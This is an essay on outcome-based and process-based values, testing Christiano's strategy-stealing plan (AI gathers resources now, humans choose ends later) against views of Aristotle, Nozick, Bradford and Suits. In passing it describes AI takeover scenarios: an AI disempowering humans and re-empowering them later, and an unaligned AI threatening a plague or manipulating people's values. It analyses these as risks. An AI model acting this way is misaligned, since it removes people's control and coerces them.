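# Outcome-based and process-based values, and the plan to gather resources now and choose ends later

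## Two kinds of value and the plan to decide later

Outcome-based values concern how the world ends up, while process-based values concern how it got there or who brought it about. Moral philosophers have long argued over how much weight each deserves, and economists and psychologists have looked for both in people's choices and in how satisfied people are afterwards. The distinction is useful in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. One influential plan in that field has AI systems gather resources on people's behalf now, while people take their time to decide what the resources are for. The plan easily suits some values, but whether it suits the rest depends on whether the things people care about will still be available once they have decided.

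Exact definitions need two more terms. An end state is how the world is at the time of assessment, described without its history. A history is the whole sequence of events and acts leading to an end state. People who hold an outcome-based value rank end states and ignore how they came about, so two histories that finish in the same end state are equally good by that value. A process-based value depends on how something comes about or on who brings it about, and by such a value one of the two histories can be better than the other. ("Process supervision" in machine learning, which means grading the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer, is a training method and a different matter.)

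Economists have mostly worked with outcomes alone. In *Valuing Processes* (2007), Martin Sandbu observed that conventional theory assumes people are indifferent to the decision and allocation processes behind an outcome. His paper builds on the economist Amartya Sen's work to relax that assumption. In *Introducing Procedural Utility* (2003), Frey, Benz and Stutzer describe the alternative as valuing the "how" along with the "what". They attribute economists' neglect of processes more to habit than to principle. Since the 1930s, economists have inferred what people value from what they choose, which could be anything, including processes, but in their models they generally define preferences over sums of money.

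### The same end state by two routes

Two people are standing on a summit at noon. One left the valley before dawn and walked up, and the other arrived by helicopter ten minutes ago. They have the same view and will fly down together. Someone who wants only to be at the top has no reason to prefer the walker's morning to the passenger's, but someone who wants to have climbed the mountain will say that the passenger doesn't have what the walker has.

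The example does not cleanly separate the two kinds of value, because the walker's end state includes sore legs, a memory of the ascent and perhaps some new skill. Someone could prefer the walk for the sake of these effects and still hold only outcome-based values. Testing for a process-based value requires making the effects equal. Suppose the passenger somehow steps out of the helicopter with the same memories, pride and fitness as the walker. Someone who still thinks the walker has something more values the climb itself, while someone who now sees no difference valued its effects. People can reasonably answer either way, and the definitions do not settle who is right.

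It also matters whether people want the climb for its own sake, which gives it final value for them, or for what it leads to, which gives it instrumental value. In Philosophy Now's *What's the Value of Mountaineering?*, Suleyman Moollan considers a hedonist explanation of why climbers accept the risks and costs: they enjoy climbing, and it is a means to happiness. If that fully explains why they climb, a safer source of the same happiness would do as well. In practice, people easily mix the two attitudes. A climber quoted on the website Farnam Street holds that "how you climb a mountain is more important than reaching the top", but just before that he recommends attention to the process because it will get the climber to the summit, much as good form gets an archer's arrow to the target. Someone who follows that advice only to reach the summit would have no reason to object to going by helicopter.

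In the other pair of cases, the citizens of one country spend two years in assemblies and committees writing a constitution. In a neighbouring country, a wise drafter who knows the inhabitants well gives them an identical text, and they adopt it. Both countries now have the same rights, courts and elections. The usual practical argument for letting citizens write their own constitution, that they know their needs better than an outsider does, doesn't apply here because the drafter got everything right. In *Founding Acts* (2016), Serdar Tekin argues that the process of making a constitution matters as much, morally and politically, as its content. If he is right, the neighbouring country lacks something, however good its text.

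Much smaller decisions provoke the same complaint. Frey and colleagues open with the example of university staff who are unhappy when nobody has properly consulted them, even if they agree with the decision. Their psychological explanation is that procedures give people information about their own standing and competence, and so affect their well-being whatever the result. This makes procedural utility somewhat narrower than process-based value. The wise drafter might hold assemblies after all, and steer them so skilfully that the citizens arrive at his text and believe it to be their own. They may feel just as good as if they had really written it. People who still object to the trick want the citizens to be the real authors, not just to feel that they are.

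Japan's postwar constitution is a rough real-world parallel. General Douglas MacArthur's staff in the American-led occupation had one week to draft it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations in *Japan's Postwar Constitution*. The constitution turned 80 in November 2026 and has never been amended, Japan Today reported in *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026). In *The Myth of the Imposed Constitution*, the legal scholar David Law (2013) challenges the common description of it as imposed and points out that it was still in place more than six decades after the occupation ended.

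Both kinds of value appear in the current argument over revising Japan's constitution. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her party in April 2026 that its basic policy was to pursue revision initiated by the Japanese people themselves, which concerns who writes the constitution. In November the opposition lawmaker Hiroyuki Konishi defended the constitution's fundamental principles as universal, a defence that would hold whoever had written them. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported both remarks in *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026). Takaichi's party also wants different content, including an explicit mention of the country's Self-Defense Forces, so it is hard to tell how much of the wish for Japanese authorship is a wish for a different text. The imagined case removes this uncertainty because the text stays the same and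 only its origin differs.

### Path, agent and date

The summit and the constitution differ in more than scale, but the term "process-based" is too broad to show how. Three questions, which apply to any value, make the differences clearer. Does the value depend on the path, so that the result would be worth less if it had come about another way? Does it depend on the agent, so that the result would be worth less if someone else had brought it about? Does it depend on the date, so that the same result would be worth less if it came earlier or later?

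A person can care about how an outcome comes about, who brings it about, or when it happens, without caring about all three. A buyer who refuses stolen land cares how the land came to market, but not who the honest owners were or in which decade they sold. A mother who wants to be the one to tell her son that he is adopted cares about who tells him, and may not much mind whether she does it in a letter or over dinner. A dying man who wants to see the sea again cares about getting there in time, but not about who drives him or which road they take.

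The dying man's wish is outcome-based because it concerns where he is and what he sees on some day before his death, but it cannot wait. The climb is process-based, and it can wait until next summer if the climber's knees are still strong enough. So whether a value can wait is a separate question from whether it is outcome-based or process-based.

For the constitution, whether the date matters depends on who the agent is. In Takaichi's formula, the Japanese people are one body that lasts through the generations. That body can become the author of its constitution in 2027 even though it was not in 1946. The delay left several generations without this good but did not destroy it. Someone else might hold that the authors must be the individuals who live under the text. On that view, no later referendum can give authorship to the adults of 1946, nearly all of whom have died.

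In other cases, the content of a process-based value rules out waiting altogether. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, an essay on AI systems that let people switch them off, Steven Byrnes (2021) contrasts the aim that "the humans will remain in control" with the aim that they will ultimately wind up in control. An AI could achieve the second aim by disempowering people now and re-empowering them much later. This would not satisfy people who wanted to remain in control, because they would have lost it in the intervening years.

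Byrnes explains the distinction between outcome-based and process-based values using the utility function, a rule that gives each possibility a number, with higher numbers for what an agent prefers. If the possibilities are future states of the world, two histories with the same end state must receive the same number, so the function cannot express process-based values. It can if the possibilities are whole histories. A person's behavior alone does not show which kind of function they have. In an example Byrnes takes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a restaurant customer with a pineapple pizza pays a cent to swap it for a mushroom pizza, pays another cent to swap back, and keeps repeating this. He is wasting his money if he cares which pizza he ends up eating, but he is buying cheap entertainment if he has no preference about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen.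 An assistant who had only watched him order could not tell whether to stop him.

### The plan

Anyone who wants to use AI to serve people over the long run faces the same difficulty, and the decide-later plan is partly a way to avoid it. An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it tries to do what the people it works for want, and unaligned if it pursues something else. The standard example of an unaligned system is an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips.

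The plan comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%, and he hopes that at least 99% of the universe's resources will then go to things that humans like. The paperclip-maker already has a goal to plan for, but "humans don't yet know what we want in the long run". Christiano answers that people can have aligned AI gather flexible influence for them, meaning resources and power whose use they can decide later, when they are ready. In the discussion below the essay, he rejects the idea that the AI should estimate its user's values and then optimise for the estimate. He suggests that a more natural strategy is to get into a good position and "ask the user later". The plan depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that for any strategy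 an unaligned AI uses to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans can use an analogous one to gain similar flexible influence.

The plan therefore gives most of the gathering to AI and puts off the choice of ends. It allows for some concern about how the resources are gathered, since Christiano wants the AI to seek them "without costs that the user would consider serious". For people whose values are outcome-based and concern the distant future, the arrangement looks harmless, because they can fund the same hospital whoever earned the money. The would-be climber may also do well, because the money can pay for boots instead of a helicopter, and an AI that manages the money does not have to do the climbing. The citizens who hoped to write their own constitution are worse off if the AI's work comes to include designing the institutions they live under. Even if they later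 replace those institutions, they will have lived until then under rules they did not make.

Christiano sees part of the problem. Among eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, he lists preferences about how one acquires resources in the short term, since an agent without such scruples could gain more of them. He expects people's short-term preferences to be mostly compatible with defence and resource acquisition, though he is not confident of this. His concern is that scrupulous people might be outcompeted and end up with a smaller share of the future. But people could also keep their whole share and find, when they came to use it, that some of what they cared about had been available only while they were waiting. So even if scrupulous people can compete successfully, it remains an open question what must be true of people's values for them to lose nothing by waiting.

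## The case for securing resources first

The main reason to gather resources before choosing ends is that people who don't yet know what they want can still lose the means of getting it. This reason is strongest when a rival has already chosen its ends. If people spend a century on moral philosophy while a paperclip-maker buys land and builds factories, they may reach excellent conclusions but have few resources left to act on them. Christiano thinks people can avoid this without rushing the philosophy, because most of what the paperclip-maker does before making any paperclips would also be useful to someone with other ends.

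Christiano starts from a rough picture in which the long-run future depends on which outcomes are physically possible and how much influence each set of preferences has. He argues that people can do little about what is possible, because that depends mostly on distant stars. Reaching those stars sooner would give people more to use, but astronomical events take millions of millennia, and present decisions shift the arrival date by decades. So unless people cause their own extinction, what they do now matters mainly because it affects who has influence later. Someone with process-based values could accept all the astronomy and still object that this picture treats the coming decades almost entirely as a contest for influence, when people will also be living in them.

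### Ninety-nine groups and one AI

Christiano's argument that people can keep their share comes from the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor. In *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, Taylor studies games in which each player picks an action and the players then divide a fixed prize. Nobody's share is negative, and the shares add up to one. The games are symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. An unknown fact about the world may also affect how the prize is divided.

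Suppose a rival controls one player in a hundred and a majority coalition controls the other 99. The majority knows the rival's policy, the possibly random rule by which it picks its action. The majority divides into 99 groups of the rival's size, and each group independently follows that rule. The rival and the 99 groups are then in the same position, so each has an expected share of 1/100, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. The majority can therefore expect 99/100 of the prize. More generally, for any whole number k, a coalition at least k times the size of its rival can secure an expected share of at least k/(k + 1).

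The 99 groups don't need to coordinate with each other, which helps because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. But the guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. A coalition with 60% of the players can form only one group as big as its rival's 40%, so Taylor's method guarantees it only half the prize, and a commenter pointed out that her theorem cannot be improved in general. Minorities may get almost nothing. In one of Taylor's games, players choose from a long list of actions, and those who make the most popular choice split the prize. A bare majority can all play the same randomly chosen action and take nearly everything. People can therefore rely on the argument only while they still hold most of the resources.

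*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates the same reasoning with a hedge fund that has a million dollars and accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. The hedge fund splits its remaining $900,000 into nine funds of $100,000, and each invests as the competitor does. However good the competitor is, the nine funds can expect to keep nine-tenths of the combined money. The plan could fail if the competitor hides its methods or employs engineers whom the nine funds cannot match.

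Outside such games, Christiano thinks copying works best for plans that gather resources. An aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned one does, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead". He means that it uses whatever procedure its rival used to find a strategy, rather than imitating each move, and so arrives at an equally good strategy for its own position. Taylor had pointed out that the best way to gain resources depends on where one stands. If a company grew rich by owning the only harbour on a coast, a competitor can't buy the same harbour, but it can learn to look for bottlenecks. Taylor thought it far from obvious how to extract such a general method from another agent's behaviour.

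Some strategies also bring influence without adding to anyone's resources. Christiano imagines a parliament with obscure rules, where one side can advance its values through a manoeuvre that the other side cannot copy. People would then need to have kept the option to set up a different parliament, and he is unsure whether even that would be enough.

He concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, as long as people go on to study how it might fail. He considers alignment the most important way it might fail. If every capable AI wanted paperclips, building one would help only the people who wanted paperclips. On the other hand, a large majority can do more than copy a minority's strategy, because it can also stop the minority from doing something harmful. This makes a reasonable case that people with aligned AI and a large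 head start could keep most of their influence, but it doesn't show that they will have either.

### People who also want to live

The paperclip-maker also has an advantage because it has no other use for its resources in the meantime. Christiano discusses this under "Other preferences", the last of his eleven possible failures. Suppose people start with 99 units of resources and the AI with 1. The AI puts everything into influencing the future, while people put in a tenth and use the rest for other things. People then have 9.9 units directed at the future, so the AI's 1 unit is 1/10.9 of the future-directed total, or about 9%, which Christiano rounds to 10%.

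If the AI starts with a fraction a of all resources and saves all of it, while people save a fraction s of theirs, the AI's share of what is saved is a/(a + s(1 − a)). When a is 1%, the AI's share rises to only about 2% if people save half their resources, and to 50% if they save 1/99 of them.

Christiano replies that it is simplest to consider only people's long-term preferences. The 9.9 units then belong, in effect, to a smaller party that saves everything, as the AI does, and can copy the AI from then on. If both sides triple their savings, people have 29.7 units and the AI has 3, so the AI still holds about 9% of the total. The AI has gained a "one-time advantage", which Christiano suggests a majority might recover by taxing savers. He doesn't give a rate, but restoring the original split in this example would require transferring about 89% of the AI's savings to people.

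The loss happens only once if people then leave their savings alone. Suppose instead that they save all 99 units at first, both sides earn 5% a year, and people spend just enough for their holdings to grow by 4%. The AI's share rises from 1% to about 2.6% in a century and reaches half after about 480 years. So people can live fairly well while they make up their minds, provided they don't take many centuries and the gap between the growth rates stays small.

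Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected to several parts of the essay in the discussion below it. He called the reply about a one-time advantage too glib, arguing that if people would wish, on reflection, that they had given the long term more weight, even a single loss could deprive them of much of the universe's potential value. Christiano answered that he too worries about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future. But people with process-based values may think the loss worthwhile if they spent the resources on lives that they valued as they lived them. In the example, human influence falls from 99% to about 91%, and in return people have used nine-tenths of their resources.

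A separate budget for the present does not help when people object to the gathering itself. Dai suggested that the best way to gain resources might involve running vast numbers of computer processes that suffer. Christiano concedes that strong scruples about such methods probably do break strategy-stealing, "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous". A majority with scruples about methods might also object to crushing people.

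Christiano also concedes that it may be hard to separate humans as the "repository of values" from humans as something people have preferences about. An aligned AI must keep its users alive because it will need to ask them what they want, but they also want to be alive for their own reasons, and to have company. An AI that cares only about paperclips could exploit this by threatening to release a plague. It could also try to talk people into wanting something else. They could prevent this by cutting themselves off from almost everyone, but he thinks they may be unwilling to do so, and that most would be very unhappy if they had to go into cold storage for safety. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden, who sorted the eleven failures into groups, attributed several to the fact that humans "don't just care about acquiring flexible long-term influence".

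### Leaving the competition to AI

In 2021 Christiano described how people might live while AI systems gathered influence for them. He proposed to decouple deliberation (such as thinking about what one wants, learning about the world and talking through disagreements) from competition (such as making money, running campaigns and fighting wars). He fears that competition will turn people into whatever kind of person is best at winning and lead them to adopt whichever ideas spread fastest, and that AI will speed this up.

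Christiano's two characters, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing until they had worked out what they wanted. But they would have to halt any economic development that might later give one of them an edge, and he doubts that people could arrange this soon. They could also compete first and deliberate afterwards, but by then years of struggle would have changed them. With aligned AI, they could compete and deliberate at the same time. Their AI systems would earn money, fight if necessary and keep them safe, while Alice and Bob thought and talked until they knew what they wanted.

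Life in the meantime would be deliberately ordinary. Christiano expects many of the people alive today to go on being human, with less hunger and illness. They would change faster than people did in the past, but never so fast that they become disoriented. They would raise children, revise their norms, and cautiously alter what they disliked about themselves. He regards this slow community as the main part of the human story, even if AI systems are doing much stranger things elsewhere.

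This plan is far more attractive to people with process-based values than leaving an AI in charge of a bank account. They would still be the ones who think, argue and decide, and the decoupling would protect the way they form their values as well as the resources they will use. But Christiano recommends ordinary life because people still have to work out what the future is for, and he trusts slow, familiar kinds of moral change more than sudden ones. He doesn't think it is the best life, which he says may well involve incomprehensible changes to the mind or highly optimised virtual reality. People who value the slow work for its own sake therefore get to do it for as long as it remains the best method. In the weirdest cases, he writes, an AI might think through what humans would want instead of deferring to real ones, though he expects people to take that step only when everyone is ready,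 many years after it becomes possible. Even if the AI reached the same answers, and so satisfied those who cared only about the answers, people who wanted to do the deliberating themselves would lose a great deal.

The separation would also be incomplete. Alice and Bob need to hear each other's arguments to deliberate well, and each can use those conversations to manipulate the other. Competition also limits foolishness. A community with very poor standards of evidence would normally lose ground, but if its AI protected its wealth, it could keep enormous resources and devote them to projects that nobody really likes. Christiano has guessed that we might lose about 10% of the future's potential value to failures of deliberation that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to harder failures. Dai's guess for the total loss was above 50%. The difference affects how much anyone should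 expect to gain from waiting.

Christiano also points out that Alice and Bob need to promise early to treat each other with respect. Both would gladly do so before either knows who will end up with more power. If they talk at a comfortable pace while their AIs race ahead, the winner may be obvious before they reach an agreement, and they can no longer make the promise in ignorance of the outcome. More resources would not restore that ignorance. Christiano has no settled answer, but he suggests a few remedies that he admits are weird. For example, Alice and Bob might agree to isolate themselves from news of the competition, or the winner might later simulate what the loser would have done after winning.

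### Viatopia

Even people who keep all their influence may use it badly. Dai complained that he and Christiano kept switching between the strategy-stealing assumption, which concerns only influence, and a broader claim that this influence would also lead to an acceptable future. The philosopher Will MacAskill has tried to describe what else a society would need for the broader claim to hold.

MacAskill works at Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". A society can aim for this state before it knows which future is best, just as a teenager with no career in mind can still see the use of a good education.

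MacAskill describes what such a society would have by adapting the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, freedom of thought, free choice of occupation and wealth. MacAskill proposes "societal primary goods", which would benefit a society whatever future its members were aiming for. His provisional list has material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and very low risk of catastrophe. The reasoning resembles instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means.

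He then adds conditions that would help a society choose well. The society should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time. Its institutions should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. Keeping futures open has option value because people may learn something before they choose.

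Viatopia therefore requires much more than flexible influence. A dictator with a loyal AI could have almost unlimited resources and complete freedom to decide later what to do with them. MacAskill told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that he thinks this is unlikely to end well. Any single ruler probably has mistaken moral views, even after reflection, and people at the top tend to stop hearing the disagreement that might correct them. He favours distributing power widely, though he accepts that the opposite view isn't insane. If many groups could each cause a catastrophe, a few powerful actors might be better at getting everyone through the danger.

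The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether it was vacuous to say that the way to a good future is to reach a state from which a good future is likely. MacAskill agreed that viatopia is a framework and not a very substantive claim, but argued that it still leads to different choices. A utopian might build an AI to carry out a favourite moral theory. Someone who prefers to solve urgent problems one at a time might rush towards AI to cure disease. MacAskill would give up some early benefits to avoid locking society into a bad future. The choices do differ, although his examples alone don't show how much delay would be worth it.

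Wiblin compared viatopia to founders of a new country who agree on how to hold a constitutional convention before they agree on any laws. MacAskill liked the comparison. He recalled the American convention as about forty people debating for three months, and pointed out that they chose a procedure that left room for experiment and change instead of giving one family permanent power. People with outcome-based values can value such a procedure because it lets later generations correct mistakes. The citizens who wanted to be the authors of their own constitution have another reason to want it, because it leaves some of the writing to them.

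MacAskill's definitions allow for this second reason. In the notes to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter version of the essay, he counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged from today. By "outcome" he means the society's whole history, so someone can hold that a future is not near-best if a dictator seized power to create it, however kind the dictator's intentions. But the definition doesn't settle whether the goods on his list are equally useful for every history people might want, since some of those histories may require people to produce the goods themselves.

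### Who does the work

In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished between labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents value. Today the same person often fills all three roles, as when people work to support themselves. Carlsmith expects AI to separate these roles, because he thinks human labour will eventually be wildly uncompetitive in almost every kind of work. Human values could still be competitive if AI systems did the labour that serves them. He finds this picture strange and questionable in many ways, but thinks its core is worth examining.

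The decide-later plan relies on the same separation, except that people supply the values last. This works well for the parents and the guard, because a better guard keeps the children safer and so gives the parents more of what they wanted.

The plan works less well for a father who wants to sit up with his sick daughter. A trained nurse might look after her better, and he may call one for that reason. But he also wanted to be the one beside her, and no nurse can do that for him. Caring for her himself is part of what he values, so handing the work over loses some of the good it was meant to bring about. The plan can still help him, as it helps the climber who spends the money on boots, because he can let an AI do his paid job while he stays at home.

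People with process-based values have more trouble when the part they care about is among the things the AI has to do to compete. Carlsmith says that if good futures require human labour to remain important to the economy, people will have to impose massive constraints on competition, a path he doesn't favour. Without such constraints, people who enjoy carpentry can still make tables, but people who want others to depend on their work may find no work that others need them to do.

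Scientific knowledge, one of MacAskill's societal primary goods, presents a similar conflict. A patient who needs a cure has good reason to want AI to find it quickly. A scientist who hoped to discover it herself may be glad of the cure, but she has lost her chance. In his comments to Christiano, Dai briefly considered a related danger. An unaligned AI might use up resources that matter for human goals to get others that matter for its own. An aligned AI that copied it would leave people with the wrong resources once they had worked out their goals. Dai set the worry aside because Christiano meant the arrangement to be temporary, with most of the universe's resources still untouched when it ended. This is a good answer for matter and energy, but the remaining resources would not restore the scientist's chance if AI had already made the discovery she wanted to make.

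## The case that some goods lie in the doing and in who does it

A scientist who hoped to discover a cure, but saw an AI find it first, has lost something only if discovering a cure has value beyond that of having one. Many philosophers think it does, but for different reasons, some of which pose a much bigger problem than others for the plan to gather resources now and choose ends later.

### Activities that are complete at every moment

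In the *Metaphysics* (book Theta, chapter 6), Aristotle uses verb tenses to separate two kinds of action. Someone who is building a house has not yet built it, but someone who is looking at a house has already seen it and can go on looking. Building is a *kinesis*, or "movement", which aims at a result beyond itself and ends when that result is reached. Seeing is an *energeia*, or "activity", which is complete at every moment it goes on. He groups learning, slimming and recovering from an illness with building, and thinking, understanding and living well with seeing.

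Murphy (2015), in *Aristotle's ΚΙΝΗΣΙΣ-ΕΝΕΡΓΕΙΑ Distinction and the Ends of Human Action*, states the test formally. If x is seeing y, then x has seen y, but if x is learning y, x has not yet learnt y. The test works better in Greek than in English because the Greek perfect tense can describe a completed action that continues into the present, so "has seen" means roughly "has seen and still sees". Some scholars, including Myles Burnyeat, think the passage is out of place in its book, but Murphy finds it consistent with the rest of Aristotle's thought.

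The distinction matters to anyone planning to wait. A builder who stops halfway has no house, but a woman who has been living well and dies suddenly has still lived well, because her life was not a means to something else. Building fits easily into a plan that treats the coming decades as preparation. Living well isn't preparation for anything, and people will either be doing it during those decades or not.

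Aristotle's view, however, does not support valuing the climb itself. In *Games and the Good*, by Hurka and Tasioulas, Thomas Hurka points out that Aristotle took the value of a movement to come from its goal. A climb ends at the summit, so on this view its value comes from being at the summit, which a passenger who arrives by helicopter also achieves.

The philosopher Kieran Setiya has given the distinction modern names. An activity is telic (from *telos*, Greek for "goal") if it aims at a final state, as walking home does, and atelic if it does not. Going for a walk is atelic because people can stop but not finish it. Setiya came to the subject through his own midlife crisis, when he saw that he would finish one paper only to start another. In *Against Seizing the Day*, Antti Kauppinen reports Setiya's complaint that people who pursue a goal are trying to be finished with something they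 value, like someone who makes friends in order to part from them.

Setiya advises people to value the atelic activities in their projects, meaning those with no built-in end point, without giving up the projects. When he writes a book he is also thinking about philosophy, and the thinking is worthwhile before the book is done. An author who had an AI write her book would miss that thinking. In MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, he gives parenting and time with friends as other examples of atelic activities.

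Kauppinen doubts that this is enough, because he thinks the activity gets its worth from the project. An accountant who uses clever mathematics to swindle pensioners, and begins to wonder what her life is for, won't be consoled by concentrating on the mathematics. Nor can a philosopher work seriously on a problem while believing that it makes no difference whether she solves it. If Kauppinen is right, hobbies may be a poor substitute for the work that AI takes over, since someone who tackles a problem that an AI solved last year knows that nobody needs her answer. But the accountant's aim is wicked, and a merely trivial aim may take less away from the activity's worth. Golfers, for example, concentrate hard without believing that anyone needs the result.

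Kauppinen is more hopeful about goods that exist only while people keep producing them, such as friendship and good government. He compares digging a canal from Lake Saimaa to the Baltic, which lasts once it is dug, with looking after a town's abandoned pets, which someone must do for as long as people abandon them. Savings could pay for the canal in fifty years, but by then they couldn't help this year's pets. Still, it probably makes no difference to the pets who feeds them. Kauppinen accepts that someone else can take over the job, and an AI might run an animal shelter perfectly well. Anyone who objects to that must think it matters who does the work.

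### The experience machine

Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a tank in which neuropsychologists could give people whatever experiences those people chose. A person in the tank would believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend, unaware of where she was. Nozick thought no one should plug in for life. His first reason was that people want to do certain things and "not just have the experience of doing them". Sometimes, he added, they want the experience only because they first want to do the thing.

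Bramble (2016), in an article also called *The Experience Machine*, reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that plugging in would not be best for a person. The second is that hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, implies that it would be. If both are true, hedonism is false. On Bramble's reading, Nozick relies on readers to find it obvious that plugging in would be worse, and doesn't argue for it. Even some hedonists admit that they find it obvious.

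Hedonists can reply that the intuition is real but misleading. People may just prefer what they are used to, since many say they would stay plugged in if they learned they had been in the machine all along. Roger Crisp suggests an evolutionary explanation. Early humans who cared about real accomplishment probably hunted better, and their groups rewarded them with food and status, so their descendants may find accomplishment valuable whether or not it is. Bramble asks how such a preference turns into a belief about what is good for people in general, and which intuitions about well-being could not be explained away like this. The second question is hard for hedonists, because a liking for pleasure presumably also helped early humans survive.

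Kraut (2024) also thinks that experiences are what make a life go well, and he would count a sense of accomplishment as a good instead of accomplishment itself. If he is right, people who wait lose nothing by doing less, so long as they still have the sense of having done something. An AI could give them that sense by deceiving them, but without deception it would probably have to leave them something to do.

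Even if Nozick is right about the tank, his example removes too much at once to show which loss matters. A person in the tank has false beliefs, changes nothing in the world and does none of the things she thinks she is doing. Someone who refuses to plug in could be objecting to any of these. Crisp, quoted by the New Statesman (2025), sums up Nozick's view as the claim that a good life must be in contact with reality, but people can be in contact with reality while someone else does all the work.

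Nozick separates these possibilities by imagining a result machine, which produces in the real world whatever result its user would have produced. The novel is a real novel, and real patients recover. He still objects, and says the most disturbing thing about such machines is "their living of our lives for us". A capable AI assistant is much more like the result machine than the tank, so this is the version that matters for the decide-later plan. Nozick gives little argument for his reaction, and it doesn't extend to everything, since few people would feel that a machine had lived their life for them by filling in their tax returns.

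In 1989 Nozick added that connection with reality is important whether or not people want it. If he is right, people could lose something important while waiting to choose their ends and not mind, and an AI that later asked them what they wanted might never learn of the loss.

### Achievement and its product

Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently brings about a product. Tying a shoelace is an achievement for a man with only one arm, though not for most people. Climbing Everest on foot is also an achievement, which a passenger who reaches the top by helicopter can hardly claim. The process can involve some luck, as the discovery of penicillin did, but the person must have some idea of what she is doing.

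Bradford then has to explain why difficulty is good when people usually try to avoid it. Her answer comes from perfectionism, the theory that it is good for people to exercise the capacities most characteristic of human beings. She counts the will as one of these capacities, and people exercise it most when something is hard. This seems to imply that everyone has a reason to wash their clothes on a washboard. Bradford accepts that even this has some value, and points to people who bake their own bread when they could buy better. But there are usually more valuable achievements to pursue. This part of her view suits the decide-later plan rather well, since an AI that does the laundry leaves people free to attempt something harder.

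Bradford rejects what she calls the Simple Product View, which holds that the worth of doing something comes from the worth of what it produces. On this view, medical research is valuable because it cures people, so nothing important is lost if an AI cures them sooner. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (Sukaina Hirji, 2018) sets out Bradford's objections. The view implies that climbing Everest is pointless, because standing on top has little value in itself. Bradford also imagines two novelists, Smith and Jones, who write equally good books. Smith has the usual frustrations, while Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, and finds the writing agonising. Bradford thinks that Jones has achieved more.

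Hirji agrees that the product can't be the whole explanation, but she thinks it counts for more than Bradford allows. She adapts Virginia Woolf's story of a brother and sister in Elizabethan England who are equally gifted poets. William has schooling, time and the London theatre, and writes masterpieces. Judith has housework and an unwanted marriage, and manages some middling sonnets on scraps of paper. If effort is what matters, Judith's achievement may be greater, and better conditions might have reduced it. Hirji finds it more natural to think that Judith's circumstances deprived her of the achievement she was capable of, which was to write great poetry. Hirji's account therefore lets capacities besides the will count, and some of these are fully expressed only in a good product.

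Hurka uses a model to show how the process can add value. Suppose each goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. A project has one main goal, which depends on two lesser goals, each of which depends on two more. The main goal is worth seven units, the two below it three each and the four at the bottom one each, seventeen in total. Seven unconnected goals would be worth only seven. Someone who reached the main goal by pressing a button might have just one unit. Hurka says the numbers are artificial, but they illustrate how two people can reach the same goal and achieve very different amounts.

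He also thinks the product matters. If freeing a nation from oppression and winning a chess tournament were equally difficult, he holds that freeing the nation would be better in itself as well as in its results. On this view the scientist's loss is worse than it first appears, because although she can still work out the cure without looking at the AI's answer, and that may be a fine achievement, she will not cure anybody by doing so.

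### Games

In games the goal may be worth nothing, which makes it easier to see what the process contributes. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper*, defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has three parts. The prelusory goal is a state that people can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. The constitutive rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, so golfers may not carry the ball down the fairway. The players accept these rules because the rules make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing, since he would use the machine if he could.

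Reaching the prelusory goal is different from winning, which Suits says "can be described only in terms of the game in which it figures" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2026). Runners who cut across the infield reach the finishing line early but don't win the race. Liam Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* recalls Suits's contrast between cheats, who care about the goal and ignore the rules, and triflers, who keep the rules and ignore the goal. Players need to pursue the goal and keep the rules. An assistant that dropped the ball in the hole to save a golfer trouble would therefore deprive her of the game she came to play.

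Suits went on to imagine a Utopia where machines provide everything people need and there is nothing left to do but play. One inhabitant takes up carpentry because it demands more skill than ordering a house by telepathy. The drawback, according to Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), is that nothing of value depends on whether anyone succeeds. Hurka similarly says that the Utopians could go through all the procedures of farming or medicine, but they couldn't have the good of feeding or curing people who would otherwise go without.

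How serious this is depends on why games are worth playing. Hurka thinks games are worth playing because they offer difficult things to achieve. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, whose view Hurka (2022) reviews, treats the aesthetic experience of one's own agency as central, such as the elegance of a good move. Tasioulas, in his half of *Games and the Good*, argues that the main good is play. People could have all of these goods in Utopia, and presumably while AI systems were gathering resources for them, but they couldn't have the farmer's good, which requires somebody to be hungry.

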